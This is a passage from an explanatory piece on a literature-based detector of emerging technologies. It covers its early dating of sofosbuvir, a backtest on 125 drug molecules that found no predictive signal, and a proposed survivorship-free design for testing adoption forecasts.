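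The closest thing to a test of practical success concerns drugs. Gracia's detector dates the rise of the hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir to July 2011, 29 months before US regulators approved it, though the lead could be as short as seven months depending on how the date is calculated. Gracia notes that one famous success proves nothing, and also tested the idea on 125 molecules, of which 16 had failed and 109 had survived. If the early signal predicted success, survivors should have had stronger signals. In random pairings of a survivor with a failure, the survivor had the stronger signal 49.6% of the time, about what chance would give. With only 16 failures, the true figure could be anywhere from 35% to 65%, so a modest effect remains possible in either direction.

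This result fits how drug development works. Researchers publish a lot about a promising molecule before trials determine whether it is safe and effective. A rise in papers can show that many people consider a molecule worth testing, but not how the tests will turn out.

A backtest for adoption could use the same design with a different success rule, such as use by at least 10% of firms in an official survey five years later. Outcome data are hard to find because surveys usually add a technology only after it has become popular, which leaves out the failures. Job advertisements and sales figures exist only for technologies that somebody tried to use or sell. An analyst could avoid these gaps by fixing a list of candidate technologies now, including obscure ones, and arranging to measure the use of all of them later.
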